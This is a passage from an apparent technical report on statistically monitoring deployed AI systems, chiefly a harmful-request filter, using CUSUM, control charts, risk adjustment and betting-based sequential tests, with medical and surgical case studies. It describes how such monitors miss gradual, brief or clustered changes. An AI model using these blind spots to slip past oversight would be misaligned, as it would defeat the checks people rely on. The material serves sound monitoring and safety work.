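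In one of Tajer's examples, the observations are zeros and ones, and the probability of a one rises from a quarter to a half. For an average run length of 2, the optimal rule raises an alarm at every one and at a third of the zeros, chosen at random. Its delay is 1.5 observations, compared with 2 for the best rule in the standard Shiryaev–Roberts family. But no company would accept a false alarm every two observations on average, and Tajer's closed formula covers only fairly short run lengths, up to 50 for the filter. In his numerical approximations for a shift in the mean of normally distributed observations, with a run length of 10, the improvement over a well-tuned Shiryaev–Roberts rule peaks at about 2 percent. The result is therefore important for the theory but gives a company little reason to abandon CUSUM.

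### Why the delay grows with a logarithm

CUSUM raises an alarm when the evidence of a change reaches a threshold, and that evidence accumulates faster when the change is larger. Lorden's proof shows how to choose the threshold for a required average run length γ. He treated CUSUM as a series of separate tests, with a new one starting at every observation. Each test multiplies the likelihood ratios f₁/f₀ from its starting point. If nothing has changed, this product has an expected value of 1, so the probability that it ever reaches γ is at most 1/γ. It therefore takes at least γ observations on average before one of the tests reaches γ by chance. CUSUM adds the logarithms of these ratios, so a threshold of b = ln γ guarantees an average run length of at least γ.

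After the change, each observation adds an average of

D(f₁‖f₀) = E₁[ ln( f₁(X) / f₀(X) ) ],

where E₁ means the average under f₁. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easy it is to tell data from f₁ apart from data from f₀. Dividing the height of the threshold by the speed of the climb gives the approximate delay:

delay ≈ ln γ / D(f₁‖f₀).

Lorden also proved that no rule can improve on this by any fixed percentage once γ is large enough.

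For a miss rate that rises from 2 to 4 percent,

D = 0.04 × ln(0.04/0.02) + 0.96 × ln(0.96/0.98) ≈ 0.00793.

If the company accepts a false alarm every million labelled cases, then ln γ is 13.8 and the delay is about 1,740 labelled cases. In that time the filter misses about 70 harmful requests, compared with 35 at the old rate. Because the delay grows with the logarithm of γ, reducing false alarms to one every billion cases would lengthen the delay by only 50 percent, to about 2,610 cases.

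The threshold of 13.8 is cautious. It guarantees an average run length of at least one million, but for this filter the actual length is about 200 million. If the company used simulation to find the threshold that gives an average run length of one million, it would get about 8.5, and the delay would fall to roughly 1,000 cases.

Small changes take much longer to detect, because D is roughly proportional to the square of the change. A rise from 2 to 2.1 percent makes the certificate's claim false, but even a CUSUM designed for that rise, with a tuned threshold, would need nearly 100,000 labelled cases to detect it.

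### Rare harms and leading indicators

Now suppose a system causes a severe harm in 1 of every 100,000 cases and the rate doubles. D is about 0.00000386. If the company wants no more than one false alarm per billion cases, ln γ is 20.7 and the delay is about 5.4 million cases, or just over ten years at 10,000 cases a week. The company could again use simulation to justify a lower threshold, of about 7.8, which would cut the delay to around 1.8 million cases, or three and a half years. Tolerating more false alarms would help less. With the guaranteed threshold, allowing one false alarm every 10 million cases instead of every billion would shorten the delay by only 22 percent.

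Over the 5.4 million cases needed to detect the change, the system causes about 107 severe harms at the new rate, half of which would not have happened at the old rate. With the tuned threshold, the total is still about 36. Because D is nearly proportional to the starting rate, the formula gives ten times as many cases for a harm that is ten times as rare, and the same 107 harms. A tenfold rise in the rate would be easier to detect, taking about 148,000 cases and 15 harms. If a harm should never happen even once, a monitor that relies on counting harms offers almost no protection, however well the company chooses the rule.

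Leading indicators, the earlier signs that safety engineers watch, can shorten the delay because they occur more often than severe harms. Suppose that the system has a near miss in 1 of every 1,000 cases, and that the rate of near misses doubles whenever the rate of severe harms does. The formula then gives a delay of about 54,000 cases, compared with 5.4 million when monitoring severe harms directly. The system would cause about one severe harm during those 54,000 cases.

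The weakness is the assumption that the two rates rise together. A new fault might double the severe harms but add only 5 percent to the near misses, because most near misses have other causes. Detecting that 5 percent rise would take about 17 million cases, three times as many as detecting the rise in harms directly. A fault that causes harm without any near misses would never show up in the indicator. The link between near misses and harms can also fail after certification, like any other assumption. Checking it requires data on the harms, and the company wanted an indicator because those data are scarce. Near misses can also rise for harmless reasons, such as more careful reporting by staff.

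### When the premises fail

These results assume that the company knows the distributions before and after the change, the change is sudden and permanent, and observations are independent and available immediately. All of these assumptions can be false for a deployed filter.

#### Unknown distributions

If the company set f₀ at the 0.7 percent miss rate from certification and designed CUSUM to detect a rise to 2 percent, the sum would also climb at a miss rate of 1.4 percent. The monitor would eventually raise an alarm even though the claim was still true. Setting f₀ at the 2 percent limit avoids this, and false alarms become rarer as the miss rate falls below that limit.

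The distribution after the change is a bigger problem. In a CUSUM designed for a miss rate of 4 percent, the sum drifts upward only when the actual rate is above about 2.9 percent. At 2.5 percent the claim is false, but the sum falls on average between alarms, so the monitor can take a very long time to respond.

The usual fix is the generalised likelihood ratio, which tries every combination of new miss rate and change point and keeps the one that fits best. Lorden proved that a rule of this kind is asymptotically as fast as a CUSUM set to the true new rate, for a broad class of distributions. Its main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. Veeravalli and Banerjee explain that the rule generally has no simple recursion, so the company has to store past observations and search them again each time. Lai showed that a window of recent observations can be enough if its length is well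 chosen. The rule also reacts more strongly to single misses, because it can fit any miss rate. A single miss taken by itself fits a miss rate of 100 percent best, and that alone raises the score to ln(1/0.02) = 3.9.

A company can instead average over the possible new rates, with weights chosen in advance, but in general this also requires old data. It can avoid that requirement by keeping CUSUM and designing it for the smallest rise that matters. At a threshold of 13.8, a version designed for 2.5 percent would detect that rate in about 23,000 cases. It would detect a jump to 4 percent in about 3,400 cases, almost twice as many as the version designed for 4 percent would need. Other monitors need no model of the change, and they come from the theory of tests that stay valid however often one checks the data.

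#### Gradual and short-lived changes

Slang spreads gradually, so the miss rate may never jump. Suppose it passes 2 percent and keeps rising by 0.1 percentage points every 1,000 harmful requests. The average contribution to the 4 percent CUSUM stays negative for about the first 8,900 requests. If we ignore random fluctuations, the sum reaches 13.8 about 15,000 requests after expiry, when the miss rate is already 3.5 percent. Xie and colleagues describe versions of CUSUM for changes that pass through several stages before they settle. These versions also search over how long each stage lasts, but they need a model of the data in each stage.

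Other changes end before CUSUM can respond. If an attack doubles the miss rate for 500 requests and then stops, the sum gains about 4 points on average, then loses them over the next 600 or so requests, and the company will probably never get an alarm. Average delay is the wrong measure here, because an alarm after the attack has ended may be worth very little. *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (2026) instead maximizes the probability that the alarm comes within a fixed window after an episode begins, in the worst case over when episodes start, for a given average run length. In the extreme case where only an immediate alarm counts, Xie and colleagues report that the best rule uses only the latest observation, which is the principle of the oldest control charts.

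These methods require the company to decide in advance how long a useful window is. Under any rule, catching more brief, mild episodes means accepting more false alarms, because such episodes leave little evidence in the data.

#### Dependent observations

Misses often come in clusters. If someone runs a script that sends 20 copies of one successful attack, CUSUM gains 20 × 0.693 = 13.9 points and raises an alarm at once, even if the miss rate over the year is well within the limit. The guarantee on the average run length doesn't cover clustered misses because it requires independent observations.

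Lai extended the theory to observations that depend on one another. The monitor uses the probability of each observation given everything that came before, instead of its ordinary probability. A twentieth copy of the same attack then adds almost no evidence, because its success was already likely given the earlier results. Lai proved that this version of CUSUM is still asymptotically optimal if the average evidence per observation after the change converges to a positive value I, and if large departures from that value are rare enough. The delay formula still holds, with I in place of D.

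Handling dependent observations requires a model of how they depend on one another both before and after the change, and such a model is hard to build for attackers' behavior. The simple recursion also usually fails, so Lai proposed searching only a window of the latest m observations. Tartakovsky and colleagues give a threshold of ln(2m/α) for keeping the probability of a false alarm in any stretch of m observations below α. With a window of 10,000 and a limit of 1 percent, the threshold is 14.5. The company could avoid most of these difficulties by counting each family of near-identical attacks once, but it would then be monitoring the share of attack families that get through, while the certificate limits the share of requests.

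#### Late observations

The theory expresses delay as a number of observations, but the company needs to know how long that takes. If reviewers label 100 harmful requests a week, 1,740 cases take more than 17 weeks. If each label also arrives a month late, the alarm comes a month later, whatever the threshold. Labelling more requests would shorten the wait, but labels cost money, so the company also has to decide which requests are worth labelling.

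## Control charts and the difference between ordinary variation and a real change

The theory of quickest detection starts from a known distribution before the change. A company has to estimate that distribution from its own records, which vary from week to week even when nothing is wrong. Suppose reviewers label 1,000 harmful requests a week while the filter's true miss rate stays at 0.7 percent. They will find seven misses in an average week, but four in some weeks and eleven in others. Control charts, which date from the 1920s, help people decide which week-to-week differences to investigate.

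### Common and special causes

Walter Shewhart, a physicist and engineer at Bell Laboratories, classified variation by what it would take to reduce it. Common-cause variation is part of the process, so reducing it means changing the process. Special-cause variation comes from outside the normal process, so someone has to find the particular cause and remove it. *Shewhart's Forgotten Lessons* (Mohammed, Cheng and colleagues, 2001) illustrates the difference with signatures. Five signatures by Mohammed differ slightly, although he wrote them all the same way. A sixth looks quite different because a co-author forged it. Studying the worst of the first five would be pointless, since the same process produced them all.

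The filter's usual seven misses a week are common-cause variation, even though each is a real failure. The company can reduce them by improving the filter, but not by asking why there were nine this week and five last week. A newly published phrasing that gets past the filter would be a special cause.

Shewhart's chart plots each new measurement against a central line at the mean, with limits three standard deviations above and below it. The weekly count of misses has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.007 × 0.993), or about 2.6. That puts the upper limit at 14.9, so a week with 15 or more misses triggers an investigation.

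Someone reading a control chart can mistake a common cause for a special one, or a special cause for a common one. Narrower limits make the first mistake more frequent. With normally distributed data, limits at two standard deviations give a false alarm about once every 22 points. Mohammed and colleagues argue against such limits in health care, where a culture of blame means a false alarm can harm the person closest to the failure.

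The chart's limits come from the filter's past behaviour, not the certificate, so the company still needs a separate check against the 2 percent limit.

### Setting the baseline

Quality engineers use control charts in two phases. In Phase I they chart past data, investigate any points outside the limits, remove those with a special cause, and recalculate the limits until the remaining points look stable. In Phase II they keep those limits fixed and compare new data with them.

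An unstable baseline can make the limits far too wide. Suppose the company uses 20 weeks of records, and an attack campaign raised the misses to about 30 a week in five of them. The average is 12.75 misses a week. If the company calculates the standard deviation from the overall spread of the 20 counts, it gets about 10.6 and an upper limit of about 44 misses, so a miss rate of 4 percent would look normal. If it instead uses the standard deviation that a steady miss rate would produce, it gets 3.5 and a limit of about 23. Most of the campaign weeks exceed that limit, and the company can remove them before it sets the final limits.

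A baseline that is too short tends to cause false alarms. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* examines the standard recommendation of 25 samples with four or five measurements each. In 10,000 simulations, the estimated standard deviation was too low about half the time, and at least 10 percent too low about a tenth of the time. With an estimate 10 percent too low, the three-sigma limits are at 2.7 true standard deviations, and false alarms come about every 144 points instead of every 370. The chapter recommends a method by Gandy and Kvaløy that widens the limits until the intended average run length holds with 90 percent probability. In an example with 100 baseline observations, this increases the multiplier from 2.94 to 3.38. With wider limits, the chart takes somewhat longer to detect a real change.

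Some monitors have no fixed baseline. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, observe that research on concept drift usually uses the average of all observations so far, including the latest one, so the baseline moves with the drift. A baseline of only recent data is even worse for detecting slow changes. Suppose a company compares each month's miss rate with the average of the previous three months, and the rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a month from 0.7 percent. The gap never exceeds 0.2 points, so the chart might never raise an alarm, even though the claim is false after 14 months.

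### Three charts compared

The Shewhart chart uses only the latest point. If the data are normal and nothing has changed, a point falls outside the three-sigma limits with probability 0.0027, which gives a false alarm every 370 points on average. If the mean shifts by one standard deviation, the nearer limit is two standard deviations from the new mean, so each point has a 2.3 percent chance of crossing it and detection takes about 44 points on average.

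CUSUM accumulates smaller deviations. For normal data, the log-likelihood rule takes a simple form. Let yₙ be the latest measurement's distance above the baseline mean, in standard deviations. Then

Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + yₙ − k),

with an alarm when C exceeds a threshold h. The constant k is half the shift that the chart should detect quickly, and a second sum watches for decreases. Franck and colleagues point out that machine-learning researchers know the same monitor as the Page–Hinkley test.

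The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, is a running average that gradually forgets old data:

zₙ = λxₙ + (1 − λ)zₙ₋₁.

With λ = 0.2, the latest observation has a weight of 20 percent, the one before it 16 percent, and so on. A larger λ makes the chart behave more like Shewhart's.

The following average run lengths come from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*. The CUSUM is two-sided, with k = 0.5 and h = 5, and the EWMA has λ = 0.2 and limits that give it almost the same false-alarm rate as the CUSUM.

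| Shift in the mean, in standard deviations | Shewhart | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370.4 | 465.4 | 465.5 |
| 0.5 | 155.2 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

CUSUM raises fewer false alarms than the Shewhart chart and detects a one-sigma shift about four times as fast. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster for shifts of three standard deviations or more, so engineers often run both. In the chapter's example, seven random values come from a stable process and eight more come after the mean has risen by about 1.3 standard deviations. All eight fall within the Shewhart limits, but the EWMA chart raises an alarm at the third and CUSUM at the fifth.

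The best chart for the filter depends on how many requests the reviewers label. With 1,000 labels a week, the weekly miss rate has a standard deviation of 0.26 percentage points. A jump from 0.7 to 2 percent is a shift of almost five standard deviations, and a Shewhart chart would detect it in the first week about 90 percent of the time. With 100 labels a week, the same jump is only about 1.6 standard deviations, so a CUSUM or EWMA chart is the better choice.

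These run lengths assume normal data, but counts of rare events are skewed towards high values. For the stable filter, a week with 15 or more misses would occur about once every 180 weeks, whereas normal data would exceed the upper three-sigma limit only once every 740 weeks.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024) used both kinds of chart in radiology. Three-sigma limits worked well for flagging individual images of the wrong type, and CUSUM worked well for detecting small, persistent drifts. In a simulation with 100 chest X-rays a day, the monitor detected within two days that the share of unsuitable inputs had risen from at most 1 percent to between 3 and 5 percent.

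### Many charts at once

A company may want a separate chart for each language, each type of harm and each version of the filter. With 50 independent Shewhart charts, the chance of no false alarm at a given time step is 0.9973⁵⁰, or about 87 percent. The company will therefore get a false alarm about every 8 steps, or every two months if it updates the charts weekly.

Widening the limits on all 50 charts to about 4.04 standard deviations would reduce false alarms across the whole set to one every 370 steps, but each chart would then need about 850 steps to detect a one-sigma shift instead of 44. CUSUM's delay increases much less because it grows only with the logarithm of the average run length. By a standard approximation, raising h from 5 to about 8.9 gives 50 CUSUM charts together the same false-alarm rate as a single chart with h = 5. The delay for a one-sigma shift rises from 10 observations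 to about 18.

Real charts are seldom independent. An update to the embeddings that feed the filter might set off alarms on 30 charts in the same week. A cluster like that suggests a shared cause, which is easier to look for than 30 separate ones.

### Adjusting for difficult cases

A surgeon who takes the most difficult patients will have more deaths than an equally skilled surgeon who takes the easiest. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, accounted for this by giving each operation a score that depends on the patient's risk. They studied 6,994 heart operations at one British centre from 1992 to 1998; 461 patients died within 30 days of surgery. They used the first two years as the baseline for a model that predicts the risk of death from the patient's Parsonnet score, a standard summary of age, diabetes, kidney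 function and other factors. Predicted risks ranged from 2.5 to 86 percent.

Their chart watches for a doubling of the odds of death. For a patient with predicted risk p, it adds

ln(2 / (1 + p)) after a death, and −ln(1 + p) after a survival.

The death of a patient with a 2.5 percent risk adds 0.67, while a survival subtracts only 0.024. For a patient with a risk of about 54 percent, a death adds 0.26 and a survival subtracts 0.43. A low-risk patient's death is therefore much stronger evidence of a problem than a high-risk patient's. With a threshold of 4.5, the chart would give a false alarm about every 9,600 patients, or roughly every nine years at this centre, and would detect a doubling of the odds of death after about 215 patients.

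When Steiner and colleagues adjusted for risk, two signals from ordinary CUSUMs disappeared. The first, in late 1994, indicated that one experienced surgeon was doing worse than his or her peers. The second, in March 1995, indicated that trainee surgeons, whose death rate was only 2.5 percent, were doing better than theirs. The signals disappeared because the experienced surgeon had been operating on harder patients and the trainees on easier ones. Many hospitals instead use a simpler running display of expected and observed deaths, but Woodall and Steiner, in *Debate*, found in simulations that the risk-adjusted CUSUM performs much better.

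#### Bristol and Shipman

Researchers have asked whether such charts could have raised an earlier alarm in two British scandals, the deaths after children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary and the murders of patients by Harold Shipman, a family doctor. Mohammed and colleagues charted infant deaths after open-heart surgery at twelve hospitals, and Bristol was above the upper limit from 1991 to 1995. They write that control charts could have provided a basis for action in 1987, but their chart for 1984 to 1987 has Bristol within the limits. Death rates among Shipman's female patients aged 65 or over were outside the limits in 1993 and from 1995 to 1998.

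Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, used a related test that also adds up evidence from each outcome. They found that it could have raised an alarm about Bristol after the publication of the 1991 national register of heart surgery. For Shipman, the alarm could have come in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and the doctors they compared him with. Retrospective results can therefore depend heavily on choices that anyone monitoring in real time would have had to make in advance.

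The researchers also knew which doctor and which hospital to examine. A health service that charted 30,000 doctors once a year with three-sigma limits would expect about 40 false alarms for high mortality every year, even if the data were normally distributed and every doctor performed as expected. To find Shipman, someone would have had to investigate all of those alarms.

#### What the adjustment can hide

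Risk adjustment works only if the risk scores are right. The Parsonnet score leaves out lung disease and how technically difficult the coronary arteries are to operate on, partly because both involve judgement. Steiner and colleagues warn that if the score included such factors, a surgeon could overstate them, knowingly or not, and always appear to do better than predicted. The way cases were recorded also made trainees look better than they were, because when a trainee ran into serious difficulty, a senior surgeon took over and the case counted as the senior surgeon's.

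Even with perfect risk scores, a risk-adjusted chart can fail to show that a certificate no longer holds. In the slang example, suppose the company's model correctly predicts both miss rates, 15 percent for requests in slang and 0.7 percent for the rest. If slang grows from 5 to 20 percent of harmful requests, the overall miss rate rises from 1.4 to 3.6 percent. The adjusted chart should not signal, because the filter is performing as predicted on each type of request. But the certificate limits the overall miss rate, so it no longer holds. The company can use the adjusted chart to tell whether the filter got worse or the requests got harder, but it needs the unadjusted rate to check the certificate.

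### Control charts for medical AI

*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) proposed that hospitals set up dedicated units to monitor and maintain their AI systems with control charts and other quality improvement tools. Its running example is a model that predicts dangerous drops in blood pressure. The model's errors are common-cause variation if they stay within the manufacturer's specification, for example within 5 mmHg of the true value 95 percent of the time. A new hospital guideline for treating low blood pressure would be a special cause, because it changes how a patient's medication history relates to later blood pressure.

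Feng and colleagues recommended separate charts for the inputs, the outcomes and the relation between them, so that an alarm would help identify what had changed. For seasonal variation, they suggested charting the difference between the observed and predicted values, which is the same idea as risk adjustment. Most of this was a proposal supported by a small simulation, and they noted that very few studies had tested continuous monitoring on medical data.

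#### The mammography studies

Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and several universities tested CUSUM on computer-aided detection of breast cancer, using a public collection of mammograms from Emory University (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026, *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis*). They introduced an abrupt drift and monitored the test negativity rate, the share of exams that the model classifies as negative. When the rate shifted by 1.5 times its standard deviation, CUSUM detected the change in an average of 5 days, with 293 days between false alarms. With about 40 exams a day, they expected almost no false alarms over 60 days.

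An earlier conference paper by much of the same team, *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*, describes a similar experiment in more detail. Each of the 1,000 runs had 60 days of ordinary mammograms, with 100 exams a day, followed by 60 days of mammograms passed through a noise filter. All the exams were free of cancer. The model's specificity, the share of cancer-free cases it correctly classifies as negative, rose from 83.7 to 87.6 percent, a shift of about 1.6 standard deviations. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, CUSUM detected the change after 3.1 days on average, and the estimated time between false alarms was 285 days.

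That estimate is somewhat uncertain because no run had more than 60 days before the change. The researchers therefore divided the total days observed by the number of false alarms. For independent, normally distributed data with a known mean, the same settings would give a false alarm about every 168 days.

The drift in the conference paper was also a rise in specificity, which counts as an improvement. The researchers monitored specificity because the collection contained too few cancers to monitor sensitivity. A model that calls more exams negative may also miss more cancers, and a chart of specificity would not show that. A hospital can calculate the test negativity rate without knowing any diagnoses, but a change in that rate could mean either that the model got worse or that the mix of patients changed.

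The 5-day delay applies only to abrupt drift. If a shift of 1.5 standard deviations built up evenly over 60 days, a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 4 would take about 38 days to raise an alarm, ignoring random fluctuations. Many real changes, such as a shift in a hospital's patient population, would be gradual like this. But a new scanner or a software update could cause an abrupt change, and for these the mammography results are encouraging. Prathapan has also presented an FDA tool that calculates CUSUM settings from an acceptable false-alarm rate and estimates the resulting delay.

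#### Risk-adjusted charts for model outputs

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) applied Steiner's method to two commercial tools that look for abnormalities in chest X-rays. They simulated deployment with 898 past X-rays from one British hospital trust. For each abnormality that each tool reports, one chart watched for a doubling of the odds that the tool would report it, and another watched for a halving. Four charts raised an alarm. They set each chart's threshold to give about a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, so if each tool reported 20 abnormalities, there would be 80 charts and about four expected false alarms. They also adjusted only for age and sex, so an influx of sicker patients could look like a change in the tool.

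Franck and colleagues also extended Steiner's method, using the model's predicted probability as the risk score. Their chart tests whether the model is calibrated, for example whether events it gives a 70 percent probability happen about 70 percent of the time. They trained a neural network to tell vehicles from animals without showing it any planes or birds. The network's raw scores were so badly calibrated that the CUSUM rose rapidly from the start, so they had to correct the scores before monitoring could begin. With corrected scores, the chart ran for 8,000 images without an alarm. Every image after that was of a plane or a bird, and the chart raised an alarm after 47 of them.

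The experiment tests an extreme case, since the share of unfamiliar images jumped from zero to 100 percent. Calibration also differs from accuracy. Suppose the request filter gave every request in a new slang a 50 percent probability of being harmful, and half of them were. The filter would be perfectly calibrated on those requests but unable to tell the harmful ones from the rest, and the chart would not raise an alarm.

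### What carries over from the factory

A factory can hold its raw materials to a specification, measure a part minutes after making it, and stop the line if something is wrong. Feng and colleagues point out that manufacturing data are much more uniform than medical data and that manufacturers have much finer control over data collection. The company with the request filter has even less control, since its users decide what to send and some are trying to defeat the filter.

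A classifier also doesn't wear out as a cutting tool does. Unless someone modifies it, it normally gives the same answer to the same input, so when its miss rate changes, the cause is usually in the requests, the policy or the surrounding software. Investigators who examine only the classifier may therefore find nothing wrong. In a hospital, the measurement can also depend on the model, because a doctor who acts on a correct warning may prevent the event that would have confirmed it.

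The statistics need some adaptation, but people in health care have already done much of that work. In a review of control charts for health care, Woodall notes that some of the methods used there developed independently of industry, and that people in each field could learn from the other. An AI company could adopt risk adjustment, for example, provided it also keeps the unadjusted chart.

The biggest obstacle may be a shortage of measurements. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), a policy brief, reports that most deployed radiology AI systems lack robust monitoring. Most existing monitoring consists of retrospective reviews of small, hand-labelled samples. If a hospital plotted the result of one such review each quarter, a CUSUM with the textbook settings would take more than two and a half years on average to detect a one-sigma shift.

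## Tests that stay valid however often one looks

A hospital that reviews its AI systems once a quarter could find problems sooner by checking every day. But an ordinary hypothesis test limits the chance of a false alarm only if the hospital runs it once, on a sample whose size it chose in advance. Repeating the test makes a false alarm more likely. Newer tests avoid this problem by measuring evidence as a gambler's winnings, and they work for proofs about motion as well as for error rates.

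### Why an ordinary test fails when repeated

Suppose the request filter's true miss rate is exactly 2 percent, the highest rate the certificate allows. Each day the company labels a fresh batch of harmful requests and runs a test with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The chance of no false alarm in n days is 0.95ⁿ, which is 60 percent after 10 days, 21 percent after 30 and 1 percent after 90.

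The company could instead pool all its labels so far and rerun the test on the total. Successive tests then share most of their data, so the probability of a false alarm grows more slowly, but it still climbs towards 100 percent. The pooled test raises an alarm when the observed miss rate is more than 1.645 standard errors above 2 percent. As labels accumulate, the observed rate gets closer to 2 percent, but the standard error shrinks as well, and the ratio of the two keeps fluctuating. For independent requests, a theorem called the law of the iterated logarithm implies that this ratio eventually exceeds any fixed limit. If the company keeps testing, it is certain to reject a true certificate in the end. (A filter with a miss rate of 0.7 percent would probably escape, but the test is supposed to protect every filter that meets the limit.)

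Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated the problem with a stream of zeros and ones whose true average was 0.6. They used an ordinary lower confidence bound, which should exceed the true average at most 10 percent of the time. The bound stayed within that limit when they calculated it once, at a fixed sample size. When they recalculated it as data arrived, the share of runs in which it had exceeded the true average at least once soon passed 10 percent.

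The company could divide its error allowance among the tests. If it gave half of its 5 percent to the first test, a quarter to the second and so on, the twentieth test would get only about 0.000005 percent. If the nth test's share were proportional to 1/n² instead, the shares would shrink more slowly, and the twentieth test would get about 0.008 percent. Both schemes make the tests stricter than necessary because they don't account for the overlap between them. In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, both gave looser bounds than a method based on betting.

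### A bet against the certificate

The betting method keeps a running score that starts at 1. Before each label arrives, the company chooses a number λ, the size of its bet that the filter is worse than certified. When the label arrives, the company multiplies the score by

1 + λ(loss − ε),

where the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, and ε is the certified limit of 2 percent. The bet must lie between 0 and 1/ε, which is 50 here, so that the score can't become negative. With λ = 1.02, a miss doubles the score and a catch lowers it by about 2 percent.

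If the certificate's claim is true, the company can't expect to profit from these bets. It fixes λ before it sees the label, so the loss is the only unknown. If the chance of a miss, given everything so far, is at most 2 percent, then loss − ε is zero or negative on average. Writing Mₜ for the score after t labels,

E[Mₜ | past] = Mₜ₋₁ × (1 + λₜ(E[lossₜ | past] − ε)) ≤ Mₜ₋₁.

The score can rise by luck, but its expected value never exceeds its starting value of 1, even if the company chooses when to stop. Statisticians call such a score an e-process.

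A theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 turns this property into a limit on false alarms:

P(Mₜ ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α.

For α = 5 percent, the threshold is 20. To see why the theorem holds, suppose the company stops when the score reaches 20, or on some fixed later date if it never does. The expected final score is at most 1, because the bets break even or lose on average and no stopping rule can change that. If p is the probability of reaching 20, the final score averages at least 20p, so 20p is at most 1 and p is at most 5 percent. The final date can be as late as the company likes, so the limit covers the whole life of the filter.

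For the earlier sample of 100 fresh requests with 3 misses, the score with λ = 1.02 ends at 2³ × 0.98⁹⁷, or about 1.1, which is almost no evidence against the certificate. A one-off exact test would reject the certificate if the filter missed 6 of the 100, but the score ends above 20 only with 8 or more misses, because the score has to stay valid when checked after every request.

The proof doesn't require the requests to be independent. But it concerns the chance of a miss on the next request given everything that has happened so far, and this can exceed 2 percent even when the yearly average does not. For example, an alarm raised while a script is repeating a successful attack would be correct about the next request, but the yearly average might still be no more than 2 percent.

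### Choosing what to test

A company can use the same method to test different hypotheses, and the meaning of an alarm depends on which one it tests. The usual starting point for monitoring deployed models this way is the 2022 work of Podkopaev and Ramdas, who test whether the error rate has risen by more than a tolerated amount. They calculate an upper bound on the error rate before deployment, then keep updating a lower bound on the error rate in service. They raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

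The company gets the lower bound from the betting score by running a separate score against every possible limit (1 percent, 1.1 percent and so on). When a score reaches its threshold, the company can reject that limit as too low, and the highest rejected limit is the lower bound. If a certificate has a fixed limit, such as the filter's 2 percent, the company doesn't need the bound from before deployment.

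This version of the betting bound assumes that the error rate in service is constant. For drifting data, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different bound, which covers the average rate since deployment and requires independent cases. They tested it on a simulated classifier by raising the share of one class from 25 to 85 percent, in steps of 10 points every 200 cases. The monitor consistently detected the harmful rise. They also monitored an image classifier that outputs a set of possible labels and is certified to include the right one at least 90 percent of the time. The alarm was for a drop of more than 5 points in that rate, and only the heaviest of three levels of artificial fog consistently triggered it.

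Timans and colleagues test the current risk rather than the average since deployment, which a good early record can keep within the limit even when the current risk is above it. Their null hypothesis is that the expected loss, given the past, is within the limit at every step. They allow any kind of shift and assume only that losses lie between 0 and 1 and that each label arrives before the next decision.

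In one of their experiments, a system had to recognise images from outside its training categories while the share of such images grew in steps. They monitored about a hundred possible settings of the system's decision threshold, with the error limit and the permitted false-alarm rate both set at 10 percent. With one label per step and a memory of 50 steps, the betting score raised an alarm on average 349 steps after the error limit was exceeded. A simple average of recent errors took only 77 steps, but it exceeded the permitted false-alarm rate for 71 percent of the settings, while the betting score stayed within it for all of them.

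The comparison was closer on satellite images of land use, which changed naturally over five years. With a memory of 365 steps, the score had a delay of 239 steps and the simple average had a delay of 137, and the average exceeded the false-alarm limit in only 3 percent of the settings. More labels helped in both experiments. In the first, ten labels per step cut the score's delay to 176 steps, but the number of labels the company would have paid for rose from 349 to about 1,760.

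The guarantee applies to each setting separately. If the company switched to whichever setting currently looked best, the 10 percent limit would no longer cover its choices.

#### Testing for changed answers

A company can also bet against an assumption of the certificate. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) starts from a method called a conformal test martingale, which ranks the model's error on each new case among its errors on earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. Let p be the rank, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The monitor multiplies its score by 1 + b(p − 0.5), where b is −1, 0 or 1, and spreads its stake over the three bets. The factor averages 1 while the ranks are evenly spread, so Ville's inequality applies.

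The ordinary version of this test raises alarms for harmless changes. Prinster and colleagues therefore give earlier cases more weight if they resemble the new mix of inputs. For example, if the share of requests in slang doubled, earlier requests in slang would count double. Their null hypothesis is that the correct answers for given inputs have not changed and that the weights are right. A second test tracks only the inputs. If both tests raise an alarm, the inputs have probably changed too much for reweighting to work. If only the main test does, the correct answers are more likely to have changed.

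In one experiment with medical spending data, the inputs shifted after 500 of 3,000 cases without making the predictions less reliable. The ordinary test raised an alarm, but the weighted test did not. On photographs with artificial changes in brightness, the ordinary test raised an alarm at the mildest level, while the weighted test raised one only at the most severe.

Prinster and colleagues also compared how quickly methods detect harmful changes in the correct answers, using three datasets and a lifetime false-alarm limit of 1 percent. Their monitor took an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases, compared with 537, 603 and 803 for the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas. However, the slower method tests whether the error rate has risen, while the faster one tests whether the pattern of errors has changed. Because the faster one responds to smaller errors as well as larger ones, an improvement can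 also cause an alarm. For the filter, an alarm from the faster monitor would be a reason to retest rather than proof that misses exceed 2 percent.

The theory behind the weighted test also needed a correction. Early versions of the paper omitted the assumption that each new case may depend on which values have occurred so far, but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues found the omission after using Claude Opus 5 to review the theory, and they now give a counterexample with three observations. The correction doesn't affect their experiments, but it could matter for a filter, because an attacker who repeats whatever worked most recently makes the order relevant.

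### Monitoring a proof about motion

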